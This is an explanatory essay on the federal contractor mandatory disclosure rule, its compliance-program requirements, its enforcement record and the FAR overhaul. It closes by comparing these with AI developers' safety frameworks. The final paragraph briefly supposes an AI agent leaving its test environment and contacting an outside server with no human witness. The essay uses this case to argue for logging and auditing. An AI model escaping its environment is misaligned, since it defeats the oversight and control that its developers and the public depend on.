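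Paragraph (c) also requires "full cooperation" with government audits, investigations and corrective actions. The clause defines this as giving investigators enough information to identify the nature and extent of the offense and the people responsible, responding promptly to requests for documents, and giving access to employees who have information. The company may still conduct its own investigation and defend itself in a dispute. The councils added that the requirement does not apply to routine audits or oblige a company to fire anyone, although the government may insist that a particular employee stop working on a contract. They also saw no reason to think it prevented a company from paying its employees' legal fees.

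Competitors, journalists and potential plaintiffs would like to see what companies disclose. The government promises to keep information confidential, as far as the law allows, if the company has marked it "confidential" or "proprietary". It will also notify the company before releasing that information under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The company can then object but cannot veto the release. The councils took the confidentiality and notification wording largely from the Pentagon's old XYZ agreement. The government may also pass the documents to any executive department or agency with authority over the subject, so a company that reports billing fraud to the Navy should expect the Justice Department to read the report.

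### Thresholds and exemptions

The clause's dollar threshold has risen from $5 million in 2008 to $7.5 million, while the 120-day minimum remains. A contract's value includes all its options, which are extra quantities or years that the government may choose to buy. The councils explained that the value of a supply schedule, under which many agencies place orders, is the expected total of those orders. The clause originally stated the $5 million figure for subcontracts. The current version in the Federal Acquisition Regulation refers to the threshold in force on the day the subcontract is awarded, so the figure can rise without an amendment to the clause.

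An inspector general's office opposed any threshold because it had seen contracting officers split purchases into smaller contracts to avoid size-based requirements. The councils replied that Congress had set the threshold and that the debarment ground would apply to every contractor anyway. They estimated that the clause would cover about 2,700 prime contractors a year, 1,050 of them small businesses. About 145,000 small businesses held federal contracts in fiscal 2006, so for most small suppliers the debarment ground is the only one of the three provisions that matters.

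Small businesses and sellers of commercial products or services are exempt only from paragraph (c), which requires larger contractors to have a compliance program within 90 days, including training, internal audits and an employee hotline. The full cooperation requirement does not apply to them either, because it is part of the internal control system in that paragraph. If their contracts contain the clause, they must still have a written ethics code within 30 days of the award, use due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct, and disclose credible evidence of the listed violations.

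This partial exemption weakens the debarment ground, which applies only if a principal knows of the fraud and fails to report it. A company without a hotline or regular audits is less likely to find fraud among its junior staff, so its principals are less likely to learn of it. The duty of due diligence reduces the problem but is much vaguer than a list of required procedures. The exemption is reasonable for a small company, whose owner may know every employee. It is harder to justify for a large company with a commercial product, which has the means to run a compliance program and may already have one for its other customers.

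Universities asked for the same treatment as small businesses, and the councils refused, citing Congress's preference for fewer exemptions. A university that holds both grants and contracts must follow the FAR for its contracts. Companies working abroad warned that European labor and privacy laws might forbid some of the reporting, but the 2008 statute expressly covered overseas contracts.

### An example of time-card fraud

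Calder Radar Services, a hypothetical company, maintains radar equipment at an Air Force base under a four-year, $20 million contract. It bills the government $90 for each hour a technician works. Calder is not a small business and its service is not commercial, so the whole clause applies.

On March 2 a technician calls the company's hotline and says that four colleagues on the night shift go home at 2 a.m. but record hours until 6 a.m. The call goes to the head of compliance, who probably counts as a principal under the councils' broad reading of the term. At this point she has only one person's unconfirmed accusation, so Calder has no duty to disclose it.

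She compares the time cards with the records from the base's gate. Over the previous six weeks, each of the four men left about four hours early on 20 shifts, which adds up to 320 hours and $28,800 in false charges. She confirms that they did not have permission to finish their paperwork at home. On March 18 the shift supervisor admits that he told them to record full shifts. Calder now has credible evidence that its employees committed fraud in connection with the contract. The company's lawyer thinks the conduct was a crime and may also have violated the False Claims Act, but Calder does not have to settle the legal question, because the rule covers both.

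On March 25 Calder writes to the Pentagon's inspector general and copies the contracting officer. It identifies the contract and the five people involved, explains how the scheme worked, gives the $28,800 estimate and says it is still checking the previous year's time cards. Calder marks the letter confidential and returns the money under the contract's payment clause. When investigators follow up, it gives them the gate records and time cards and makes the technicians available for interview, but withholds its lawyer's interview notes.

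A week between the supervisor's admission and the letter would be hard to criticize. If Calder had delayed the letter until September to finish reviewing the previous year, an investigator could reasonably argue that it had credible evidence from March 18 and should have made an initial disclosure.

If the gate's card reader had been broken and the maintenance logs showed the four men working until 6 a.m., the accusation would not be credible and Calder would have nothing to disclose. The rule does not require Calder to record why it reached that conclusion, though the councils agreed that keeping such records would be wise.

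Suppose instead that the general manager learns of the supervisor's admission on March 18 and withholds the letter because the Air Force is about to decide whether to extend the contract. If the technician who called the hotline then files a whistleblower suit, the government has grounds to debar Calder for both the fraud and the general manager's silence. Assuming the Air Force makes its final payment on June 30, 2028, his silence can count against Calder until June 30, 2031. The councils acknowledged that the question of timely disclosure would not come up unless the government learned of the fraud from someone else, and thought it unlikely that an agency would debar a company without finding that a violation had occurred.

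Some contractors would consider this episode too minor to report to an inspector general, and one commenter had complained about the NRO's investigations of similar early departures. The councils responded by narrowing the list of crimes, but the rule still covers a false time card that leads to a false invoice, because that is fraud.

### The current text and the FAR overhaul

The disclosure duty has barely changed since 2008. The version of 52.203-13 in the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation dates from November 2021, and its disclosure paragraph is nearly word for word the original. The clause differs mainly in its threshold for subcontracts, its use of the newer term "commercial product or commercial service", and its examples of a principal, which no longer include the head of a subsidiary but still end with "similar positions".

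Many agencies no longer use the codified text of FAR Part 3. Executive Order 14275 set the policy in 2025 that the FAR should contain only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". In September 2025 the FAR Council released a model rewrite of Part 3. The official notice, *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), described it as part of an effort to use plain language and remove content that no statute requires. Agencies adopt these models through class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the codified FAR, and generally had 30 days to do so, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. The Department of War's deviation took effect on February 1, 2026, about two weeks after the Department of Commerce's. Each remains in force until the agency withdraws it or the FAR incorporates the new text.

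The law firm Schwabe (2025) quotes a passage of the new Part 3 under which a contractor may face suspension or debarment for "knowingly failing to promptly disclose" credible evidence of the listed violations. The passage keeps the period of three years after final payment. It replaces "timely" with "promptly" in one sentence but still uses "timely" in the next, so the drafters probably did not intend a stricter deadline.

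A more important difference is that the quoted sentence refers to a failure by the contractor and omits the words "by a principal". An agency relying on that sentence alone might argue that a junior employee's knowledge was enough. But the grounds for debarment are in Part 9, which as codified requires a failure by a principal. The sentence in Part 3 only summarizes those grounds, and it would be surprising if a plain-language edit had removed a protection that the councils added deliberately in 2008.

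One of the June 2026 proposals to make the overhaul permanent covers Part 3 and Part 49, which deals with contract termination. The FAR Council published it on June 23 as Federal Register document 2026-12562, with comments due July 23 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). PolicyRisk's brief summary, *Feds Launch Revolutionary Acquisition Rule Cleanup* (2026), reports that the proposal moves procedural instructions with no basis in statute into guidance and keeps statutory obligations. The summary mentions no change to the disclosure duty and notes that several clauses in the 52.203 series, which includes the disclosure clause, would apply to commercial purchases. The National Law Review describes the changes to ethics and conflict-of-interest rules as a shift from uniform procedures to more flexible, risk-based standards.

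The executive order's test protects the basic duty to notify, which is based on the 2008 statute, better than the parts the councils added on their own authority. Those additions, which cover False Claims Act violations, the role of inspectors general and the threat of debarment, would have to qualify as essential to sound procurement. They probably do, since the Justice Department and the inspectors general pressed for them, but the FAR Council could remove them without asking Congress.

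Any change to the debarment ground would have to come through Part 9. The last completed amendment of the suspension and debarment rules, in January 2025, aimed to bring them closer to the separate rules for grants. According to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* (2025), it mainly clarified how mitigating and aggravating factors apply to individuals, and the two systems still differ on whether a proposed debarment excludes a company. The FAR Council's second set of proposals, which came out on September 18, 2026 with 30 days for comment, covers 16 parts, including Part 9. Wiley Rein's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) warns that the proposed rules sometimes go further than the deviations. It describes no change to the disclosure ground, but it is a timeline and doesn't analyze each provision. Its latest entry, from September 25, lists no final rule for any part, and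 the firm expects the last set of proposals before the end of the year.

According to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, the FAR Council is considering giving every overhauled clause a number that begins with 52.4, so that buyers can tell old clauses from new ones. Contracts already signed would generally keep the old numbers.

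## What contractors have disclosed since 2008

By August 2009, eight months after the mandatory disclosure rule took effect, the Pentagon's inspector general had received 56 disclosures, according to Government Executive's *Contractor reports of violations flowing into Defense IG's office*. The voluntary program had been receiving fewer than ten a year. The number later grew to several hundred a year, mostly about employees who charged the government for hours they did not work. It is much harder to tell whether contractors now report the serious frauds that prompted the rule.

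### Disclosures to the Defense Department

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) renamed its old program the Contractor Disclosure Program and used it to receive reports under the new rule. *Mandatory Disclosures for Federal Government Contractors* (Sacilotto and Muhlendorf 2018), a presentation by two Wiley Rein lawyers, gives counts for two later half-years. The most recent figure comes from a fact sheet (DoD OIG 2026). The table gives selected counts, with monthly averages because the periods differ in length.

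| Period | Disclosures | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 to August 2009 | 56 | 7 |
| October 2016 to March 2017 | 274 | 46 |
| October 2017 to March 2018 | 113 | 19 |
| Fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | 422 a year | 35 |
| 2026 fact sheet, period not stated | 410 | 34, if it covers one year |

The fact sheet's figure probably covers fiscal 2025, which ended in September of that year. The sheet's list of overseas operations that the inspector general oversees includes Operation Southern Guard, which the office took on between April and September 2025, but not Operation Southern Spear, which it took on in the following six months. The figure is also close to the annual average for the previous three years.

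The Pentagon now receives 422 disclosures a year, more than the 325 that contractors made in the first eight years of the voluntary program. That is also about 50% more than the 284 a year that the FAR councils had predicted for the whole government.

The number of disclosures has not risen steadily. It fell by more than half between the winter of 2016–17 and the following winter, and the two lawyers offer no explanation. Part of the reason may be how companies file. Sacilotto and Muhlendorf list "batch" disclosures among the choices a company has to make. A contractor that finds ten false time cards in a year can report them to the inspector general in ten letters or one, so the same misconduct can produce different counts.

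The counts also include more than the crimes and False Claims Act violations the rule lists. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepts reports of significant overpayments through the same program, and contractors may use it to report parts that they suspect are counterfeit or that do not meet specifications. Some of the 422 disclosures a year may therefore concern defective parts from a supplier, with no suspicion of fraud by the contractor reporting them.

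The inspector general's semiannual reports to Congress have become a less useful record of the program. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2019) has a section on contractor disclosures. The contents lists of its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) and *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), which cover April to September of those years, show no such section. Congress revised the required contents of these reports in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, and the requirements the office now lists do not include contractor disclosures. The latest report, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), came out on May 29, 2026, and covers October 2025 to March 2026. The summary that accompanies it gives totals for audits, criminal recoveries and misconduct investigations but not for disclosures.

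### Disclosures to the General Services Administration

GSA receives far fewer disclosures. Miller reports that contractors made 59 between December 2008 and the end of May 2012, or about 17 a year. His office had closed 24 of them and recovered more than $3.4 million. The other 35 were still open, which suggests that the mandatory program had delays like those GAO had found in the Pentagon's voluntary one.

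The government was lenient with the companies that came forward. Miller's office had not referred any of the 59 disclosures for suspension or debarment, and had referred only one to the Justice Department for possible civil or criminal litigation. The government suspended one company that had made a disclosure, but in connection with an indictment on related facts. Miller had an interest in publicizing this record because he was trying to persuade contractors that they were better off reporting.

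The number of disclosures had fallen further by 2018. Sacilotto and Muhlendorf count five disclosures to GSA between October 2017 and March 2018, down from seven in the same months a year earlier. Between October 2017 and March 2018, the agency also finished evaluating eight disclosures and recovered more than $1.4 million, an average of about $175,000 per disclosure.

The two agencies' figures overlap. Miller's office had received another ten disclosures from the Pentagon's inspector general, because many cases involve both agencies. A government-wide total would require collecting every inspector general's counts and removing the duplicates.

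### Time cards and other subjects

Most disclosures are about time cards. Frank Albright, a policy director in the Pentagon inspector general's office, told Government Executive in 2009 that most involved misconduct by a single employee. Typically, the employee had not shown up for work, had billed the wrong contract, or had spent three or four hours a day on the internet for three months. At the $90 an hour that Calder charged in the earlier example, four hours a day for 60 working days would cost the government $21,600.

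The pattern had not changed much nine years later. Labor mischarging made up 68 percent of the Pentagon's disclosures (about 77 of 113) between October 2017 and March 2018. Sacilotto and Muhlendorf describe many of the time-charging cases as very minor and write that in the vast majority, the company had already disciplined the employee.

Patrick Gookin, who ran the inspector general's hotline, also mentioned overpayments and false claims in describing the disclosures to Bloomberg in 2019. The inspector general's semiannual report at the time cited $4 million in potential recoveries for causes such as counterfeit or substandard parts, false certifications and theft of government property. In July 2025 a California defense contractor and a private equity firm agreed to pay $1.75 million to settle False Claims Act liability over cybersecurity violations that they had disclosed themselves. The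 case shows that a company's failure to protect its systems as its contract requires can fall within the False Claims Act. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might have to disclose a breach of its safety framework if its contract made the framework binding and it knowingly billed the government without following it.

It isn't always clear from the letters what kind of violation the company found. Miller writes that most contractors described the conduct as overbilling, and some did not say whether they were reporting under the rule. They feared that an admission of fraud could count against them in litigation. His office therefore ignored the company's label and classified each report by its facts. Official tallies of disclosures by type depend on such judgments, which different inspectors general may make differently.

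The Pentagon handles most disclosures without a criminal investigation. Of the first 56, its inspector general's office had referred fewer than ten to investigative agencies and had resolved most by adjusting contracts and bills. Each report still took considerable work because the staff had to consult the buying agency, the office that administered the contract, the investigators and the Justice Department, which were often in different parts of the government. Lynn McCormick, the program's manager, had added staff by August 2009. At 422 disclosures a year, the office has to start this process about eight times a week.

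According to Sacilotto and Muhlendorf, the Fraud Section of the Justice Department's Criminal Division reviews every disclosure but opens very few cases as a result. The department's civil lawyers act on many more of the disclosures. When prosecutors pursue a contractor, the case usually comes from an inspector general or a whistleblower suit, not from the company's own disclosure.

Individual employees may fare worse than the company. The Pentagon's inspector general requires the company to name the people involved, and a debarring official often then asks whether they are fit to work on government contracts. Employees may also lose their security clearances. Disciplining them can cause trouble too, because some officials expect it while others suspect the company of scapegoating them for a larger problem.

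### The money returned

In the first decade of mandatory disclosure, defense contractors returned more than $200 million to the government, according to a tally by the inspector general's hotline staff reported in *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste* (Capaccio, Bloomberg, 2019). The article first says contractors "returned" the money but later calls it "self-reported possible overpayments". These amounts could be quite different, since a company may eventually pay more or less than it first estimated. Gookin said that some disclosures led to larger recoveries than the company had first reported.

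Even at face value, the sum is modest. The voluntary program had recovered $215 million by the mid-1990s, after GAO's correction. The mandatory program brought in about as much in ten years as the voluntary one had in roughly eight, despite far more disclosures and without adjusting for inflation. The two programs may have counted recoveries differently, but the comparison fits the evidence on time cards. The rule seems to have added a large number of small cases.

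The recoveries from disclosures are also small beside what the government wins through the False Claims Act. In fiscal 2017 the Justice Department recovered $3.7 billion under the Act, according to Sacilotto and Muhlendorf. About $750 million of that came from procurement and everything else outside health care and housing finance. Contractors' disclosures to the Pentagon brought in an average of $20 million a year, less than 3 percent of that $750 million. Whistleblower suits accounted for $3.4 billion of the $3.7 billion. Disclosure and False Claims Act recoveries can overlap, because a company may disclose a fraud and then settle a False Claims Act case about it.

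Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022) reported that the department recovered $13.2 million from contractors between October 2021 and March 2022. The money came from investigations of allegations made to the Pentagon's hotline, which also takes complaints from civilian employees and military personnel, so the figure does not measure contractor disclosures.

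### Sierra Nevada's disclosure

The inspector general cited the Sierra Nevada Corporation, a defense contractor, as an example of a larger case. In December 2012, after a preliminary inquiry, the company told the inspector general that the Pentagon might have overpaid it for development costs on some contracts. It kept investigating and later supplemented the disclosure, identifying $6 million in potential overpayments. The Justice Department had recommended this sequence in 2008.

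Criminal investigators from the Pentagon inspector general's office and the Navy then opened their own inquiries, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' costs, reviewed the paperwork. In February 2017 the company agreed to pay $14.7 million to settle the Justice Department's allegation that it had violated the False Claims Act by knowingly misclassifying costs, which inflated the overhead rates the government paid.

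Overhead consists of costs, such as rent and accounting, that a company cannot assign to one contract. The company spreads them over all its contracts, usually as a percentage of some other cost. Suppose a contractor spends $50 million a year on labor and $20 million on overhead, so it adds 40 percent to the labor cost of each contract. If its accountants wrongly move $2 million of one project's costs into overhead, the rate rises to 44 percent. A Navy contract with $10 million of labor then costs the Navy an extra $400,000, even if the project has nothing to do with the Navy. Each invoice applies the company's stated rate correctly, so a contracting officer who checks invoices won't see anything wrong. The company's own accountants are much better placed to notice, so this is a good example of the kind of fraud that a disclosure duty should uncover.

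The settlement was almost two and a half times the $6 million the company had identified. If that was the government's entire loss, Sierra Nevada paid more than the double damages available to a company that comes forward promptly. But the government may have calculated a larger loss, and Capaccio does not report its estimate. At double damages, a loss of $7.35 million would produce the same settlement.

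Sierra Nevada's case is discouraging for managers who hope that disclosure will close a matter quickly. The company spent more than four years under investigation, longer than the average closed case in the voluntary program, and paid far more than it had reported. But other contractors could also see a reason to disclose, since Capaccio mentions no prosecution or debarment, and the company might have faced triple damages if a whistleblower had sued first. The company said afterwards that it had adopted stricter accounting processes and added training.

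### Penalties for silence

Neither Miller nor Sacilotto and Muhlendorf name a company that the government suspended or debarred solely for failing to disclose. Such cases may exist, but citing one would have strengthened both Miller's warning to contractors that silence could lead to exclusion and the two lawyers' argument that a cover-up is worse than the crime.

Government-wide totals of suspensions and debarments don't show how often an agency relied on a company's failure to disclose, because they cover every ground for exclusion, from fraud to poor performance. Sacilotto and Muhlendorf, citing the committee that coordinates exclusions among agencies, report 604 suspensions and 1,423 debarments in fiscal 2017. Those figures were lower than the year before but nearly double the 2009 level.

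Cases of this kind are likely to be rare because, as the councils had foreseen, an agency usually learns of a company's silence only by discovering the violation itself, which is normally already a ground for debarment. The debarring official can rely on that violation without proving a knowing failure to disclose. The official may still treat the silence as a sign that the company's managers cannot be trusted, in which case it would affect the outcome without being the formal ground.

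Inspectors general have tried to limit partial disclosure. Some contractors reported only to the contracting officer, which Miller considered a breach of the rule. He warned that if a company settled a matter as an overpayment and his office later found credible evidence of fraud, he would not count the settlement as an adequate disclosure. He also noted that the rule makes no exception for matters the government already knows about, so a company under audit may still have to disclose.

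Agencies rarely use the penalty, which could mean that contractors obey the rule or that agencies seldom catch those who don't. Managers deciding whether to report have no well-known case to help them judge how serious the government is about enforcing the penalty.

### Whether the rule made contractors more candid

Reports to the Pentagon's inspector general rose from fewer than ten a year to 56 in eight months, which is good evidence that the rule caused more companies to report there. Fraud is unlikely to have increased so quickly, and the rule was the obvious change. But the increase does not show how much new information the government received. If Angela Styles was right that contractors had routinely disclosed outside the voluntary program, part of the increase came from companies that would previously have reported to someone else.

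Changes in later years are even harder to interpret. Suppose that contractors' employees commit 1,000 violations a year, and the companies discover 200 and report 100. Reports would double to 200 if companies disclosed everything they found. They would also double if better audits uncovered 400 violations and companies still reported half, or if employees committed 2,000 violations and companies discovered and reported the same shares as before. The government would be better off in the first two cases and worse off in the third, but the inspector general would publish the same figure in all three. As with the voluntary program's falling numbers, the count alone cannot show which case occurred, because no one observes what companies conceal.

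Companies may also report matters that are not violations. Robert Burton, a contractors' lawyer who had been acting head of the White House's procurement policy office, was surprised by the 56 early disclosures. He suggested that some companies were "just covering themselves" because the penalty for failing to report was severe, and he urged those in doubt to consult a lawyer to avoid sending frivolous disclosures. His clients had an interest in a narrower duty, but Sacilotto and Muhlendorf write that some regulators also complained about the quantity of disclosures relative to their quality, even though the regulators held that no amount was too small to report.

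Other regulators, by the same account, doubted that companies were reporting all their misconduct. The two complaints are compatible. A company can disclose that a technician padded his time card with little harm to itself, because it can discipline him and repay the money. Admitting to a scheme that a division's managers designed is far more damaging, and the people who would have to report it may be the ones responsible. A disclosure duty is therefore likely to produce many reports about junior staff and few about senior management. The mix of subjects fits that pattern, though time-card fraud may also just be more common. A duty on AI vendors to report every safety failure, however small, could produce a similar mix, with many reports of minor faults and few of the incidents that executives would most like to hide.

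A better measure of candor would be how often companies had already reported the frauds that the government discovered by other means, such as audits and whistleblower suits. Before the rule, one inspector general's office said that companies had not reported the fraud in the vast majority of its cases. A sharp fall in the unreported share afterwards would be strong evidence that the rule worked. Sacilotto and Muhlendorf's remark that criminal cases still came from inspectors general and whistleblowers suggests that the share had not fallen much by 2018, at least for the most serious frauds. But the remark is a line on a slide with no supporting figures, and prosecutors may prefer cases in which the company did not come forward.

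Researchers could also compare contracts just above the clause's dollar threshold with contracts just below it. The difference would probably understate the rule's effect, because the threat of debarment applies to contracts of every size and a company with one small contract often has a larger one elsewhere. Random audits of both groups would help by revealing unreported violations. The counts that inspectors general publish include no such comparison group.

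## The compliance programs the rule required

Paragraph (c) of the disclosure clause requires contractors to set up an ethics training program and an internal control system within 90 days of winning a contract, unless the contracting officer allows more time. These measures are meant to help uncover the misconduct that contractors must report. Small businesses and sellers of commercial products or services are exempt from paragraph (c).

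### What contractors must build

The training must suit each person's job and reach managers, employees and, where appropriate, agents and subcontractors. For example, a buyer who chooses suppliers needs to recognize a kickback, while a technician mainly needs to know how to record hours.

The internal control system is the larger task. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the company must make someone senior responsible for it and provide enough staff and money. The company must also make reasonable efforts to keep people out of senior posts if a proper check would have shown that they had breached its ethics code. It has to audit for criminal conduct, periodically reassess where crime is most likely, and evaluate whether the system works, especially after finding a crime. Employees must have a way to report suspected misconduct anonymously or confidentially, such as a hotline. The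 company must discipline people who commit misconduct and those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect it. It must also disclose credible evidence of the listed violations and cooperate fully with investigators.

Under these duties, Calder, the hypothetical radar company, would have to punish the night-shift supervisor and also ask why nobody had compared the time cards with the gate records before a technician called the hotline.

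The clause does not specify who inside a company decides whether evidence is credible. Large contractors often leave this decision to a committee of lawyers, compliance staff and auditors, and hire outside lawyers if senior managers are under suspicion. The government may supervise a company's inquiry. In December 2011 Boeing told the National Reconnaissance Office's inspector general that an employee might have charged up to 188 hours to a contract while spending much of her time on Facebook. According to a National Reconnaissance Office case file (2015), Boeing investigated under the inspector general's oversight and the allegation proved true. The last investigative step, a review of the credit due to the government, came in June 2015, three and a half years after Boeing reported the employee.

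### The sentencing guidelines

The FAR Council took these elements from the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which judges use to set fines for convicted companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Remedying Harm from Criminal Conduct, and Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2005) begins its definition of an effective program with the duty to "exercise due diligence to prevent and detect criminal conduct". Paragraph (b) of the clause repeats the phrase.

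A judge calculates a base fine, then adjusts it for the company's culpability. As the U.S. Sentencing Commission explains, four factors increase the punishment: involvement in or tolerance of the crime, a prior record, violation of an order, and obstruction of justice. Two factors reduce it: an effective compliance program, and self-reporting, cooperation or acceptance of responsibility.

Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), a company starts with five points, and the judge multiplies the base fine by between 1 and 2, so a base fine of $10 million gives a range of $10 million to $20 million. An effective program removes three points, which lowers the range to $4 million to $8 million. Prompt reporting, full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility remove another five, which lowers it to $500,000 to $2 million. A company that unreasonably delays reporting the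 crime loses the credit for its program.

Companies therefore had a financial reason to build compliance programs well before 2008. The Pentagon's purchasing rules also recommended most of the same elements, including training, audits, discipline and reporting to the government, but did not require them. By 2007 the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Council considered the recommendation too weak. Its first mandatory rule took effect that December and required ethics codes, training and internal controls, but exempted small businesses from the last two. The rule's preamble shows that disclosure and full cooperation were removed from the draft and left for the next rulemaking, which produced the 2008 rule.

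The guidelines were written for judges, who look back at a program after a crime and can see what it missed. A contracting officer who checks a program 90 days after award can see little more than policies, training records and a hotline number.

### What the largest contractors already had

In September 2008, while the councils were finishing the rule, GAO began surveying the 57 companies that had each won more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2006. GAO's *Defense Contracting Integrity* (2009) reports that 55 of them had ethics programs and an internal reporting channel, and that 54 let employees report anonymously or confidentially. Fifty-two had an internal audit function that reviewed the ethics program.

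The companies' answers were weaker on senior oversight and subcontractors. The ethics office reported to the chief executive at least quarterly in 32 companies and to the full board quarterly in 15. Fifty companies required ethics training for permanent employees, but only 12 required it for independent contractors and consultants, and four for subcontractors' employees. Companies told GAO or the FAR councils that they expected trouble checking whether subcontractors had their own programs, particularly abroad.

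Thirty-four companies had a policy of voluntarily reporting contract violations to the government. Yet the Pentagon's voluntary program accepted only nine disclosures from all contractors in 2008. The companies may have found few violations, reported them to other officials, or kept them to themselves. A written disclosure policy was therefore a poor guide to how often a company would disclose violations to the program. After the councils published the rule, GAO visited four of the companies and found that all four were changing their policies to make disclosure mandatory.

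In the survey, the largest contractors reported having most of the required program parts, but GAO did not test whether the programs worked. The survey stayed open until March 13, 2009, according to a GAO supplement (2009), so some companies may have answered after the rule took effect. The survey did not cover smaller firms, and the Pentagon bought from more than 85,000 contractors in fiscal 2008.

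### Who checks the programs

When the rule took effect, no Pentagon office had clear responsibility for checking that contractors had built the required programs. GAO spoke to nine officials who administered contracts with seven large companies, and most had no plans for routine checks. Some were willing to check but wanted instructions on what to look for. Inspector general staff and contract auditors thought the job belonged to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers many of the Pentagon's contracts. A senior official at that agency suggested that the auditors do it instead.

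In July 2009 the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) added the new requirements to the guidance for its reviews of contractors' internal controls, which it carried out every three or four years. In May 2011 the FAR Council made contract administrators responsible for ensuring that contractors had implemented the programs, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The change did not settle how thoroughly the administrators should check. Redstone GCI, a consultancy, tells contractors in its blog post *What are the FAR Requirements for a Code of Business Ethics* that DCAA auditors examine compliance with the clause when they audit accounting systems.

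GAO also worried that company hotlines would divert reports from the government. The 2007 rule excused contractors with their own hotlines from displaying posters for the Pentagon's hotline, which received nearly 14,000 contacts in fiscal 2008 and referred 2,000 cases for investigation. Employees who called their company instead gave the government no immediate notice and, at the time, lacked the federal protection against retaliation that came with calling the Pentagon. Since September 2011 the Pentagon has required its contractors to display its posters even if they have their own hotlines. Congress later extended this protection against retaliation to employees who report to a company official responsible for investigating misconduct.

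### Kickbacks at Boeing's satellite unit

Boeing Space and Intelligence Systems, in El Segundo, California, built satellites for NASA, the Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office. From 2005, one of its procurement officers, Mark Allen, gave suppliers confidential bidding information for cash. According to *7 Charged In Scheme To Pay Hundreds Of Thousands Of Dollars* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California), the metal company A&A Fabrication and Polishing paid about $100,000 to Allen and $650,000 to a middleman. In return, it received about $4.5 million in orders for tooling parts.

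MyNewsLA reported that Boeing stopped buying from A&A in 2009 because of poor work. A&A's vice president, Alfred Henderson, kept selling to Boeing through a front company that made office furniture. Allen pleaded guilty in May 2013, and Henderson pleaded guilty after prosecutors announced the case in April 2015.

According to Boeing, a tip to its internal ethics system exposed the scheme (Scott and Shalal, *Boeing employee pleads guilty to taking kickbacks for bid information*). The company investigated and later told the government that it suspected an employee of taking kickbacks. The prosecutors' announcement credits Boeing with full cooperation but does not mention a tip or a disclosure. Holland & Knight's *Boeing Kickback Case Underscores Critical Importance of Compliance Programs* (2015) calls the case a success for the company's compliance program. The law firm sells advice on such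 programs, but its description is fair in the limited sense that someone who knew of the scheme used the channel, the company followed up, and prosecutors obtained convictions.

The program was slow, however. The orders continued until February 2012, about seven years after the scheme began, and Boeing's supplier checks did not stop a company it had rejected from returning under another name. Boeing had also strengthened its ethics controls under an earlier settlement of more than $600 million over alleged ethics violations and a dispute about documents taken from Lockheed. The 2008 rule was not solely responsible for the hotline, or even for the disclosure, because contractors had had a separate duty to report suspected kickbacks since 1986.

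### Working programs and paper programs

Holland & Knight warns that a compliance program "cannot exist only on paper". Prosecutors assess programs using the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which asks whether a program is well designed, has enough resources and authority to function, and works in practice. They may ask, for example, whether employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company has ever tested the hotline by tracking a report from start to finish. The 2024 edition, which the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance says still guides assessments, added questions about how companies manage the risks of their own use of AI.

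GAO's survey mostly covers how the programs were designed. The evidence on whether they work is mixed, even within one company. Boeing's controls caught the employee who charged for time on Facebook. But the company failed to answer a request for records in another billing inquiry, and the inspector general had to issue a subpoena in 2011, according to the National Reconnaissance Office (2017). A different case began outside the company, with a call in August 2014 that led to a $25 million False Claims Act settlement with a Boeing subsidiary, and the Pentagon's inspector general later honored the whistleblower, as reported in Federal News Network's *DoD IG recognizes whistleblower for hotline tip that led to $25M settlement*.

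Most large contractors' compliance programs do find misconduct by junior staff, as their many time-card disclosures show. Schemes run by senior managers are harder for the programs to find and report, because those managers control the compliance office's budget and may decide what happens to its findings. A call to the government's hotline bypasses those managers.

The Justice Department has recently increased the rewards for reporting, for companies and their employees. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes a department-wide March 2026 policy that offers companies a clear path to avoiding prosecution if they report themselves, cooperate and correct the problem. A pilot program that began in August 2024 also pays whistleblowers in some corporate cases. A company that wants to report a problem to the department before its employees do needs an internal channel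 that those employees trust.

### Counterparts at AI developers

AI developers have adopted some of the same compliance measures for their safety frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy comes closest to paragraph (c). It kept the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy and its resources, and promised staff a way to report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Reports about the officer would go to the board. Anthropic also committed to protecting people who reported, correcting proven breaches and commissioning an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

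Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's policy on raising concerns, and the company commits to investigating it. A group of senior staff advises on safety decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Exit agreements can discourage such reports. Until 2024, OpenAI's agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of equity if they criticized the company, and it dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

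The hotline, the senior officer and the periodic review therefore have counterparts, and a promise of corrective action partly substitutes for discipline. Neither framework describes staff training comparable to what the clause requires. The largest difference is what happens after a report. At Calder, a substantiated hotline call leads to a letter to the inspector general, while under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a substantiated breach went to the board. Anthropic promised in the policy to notify the government only when a model needed stronger safeguards than the company's baseline, whether or not anyone had breached the policy.

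A hotline may also be less useful for AI safety incidents than for fraud. At least two people know about every kickback scheme, and either of them, or a suspicious colleague, can call. When an AI agent leaves its test environment, there may be no human witness, and the company will then learn of it only if its software records what the agent did and someone reads the record. For an AI developer, the clause's requirement to monitor and audit is probably more important than its requirement for a hotline. A hotline could still help, because a log may show that an agent contacted an outside server, but an employee may be the only person who can explain that managers knew of the weakness and postponed the repair.

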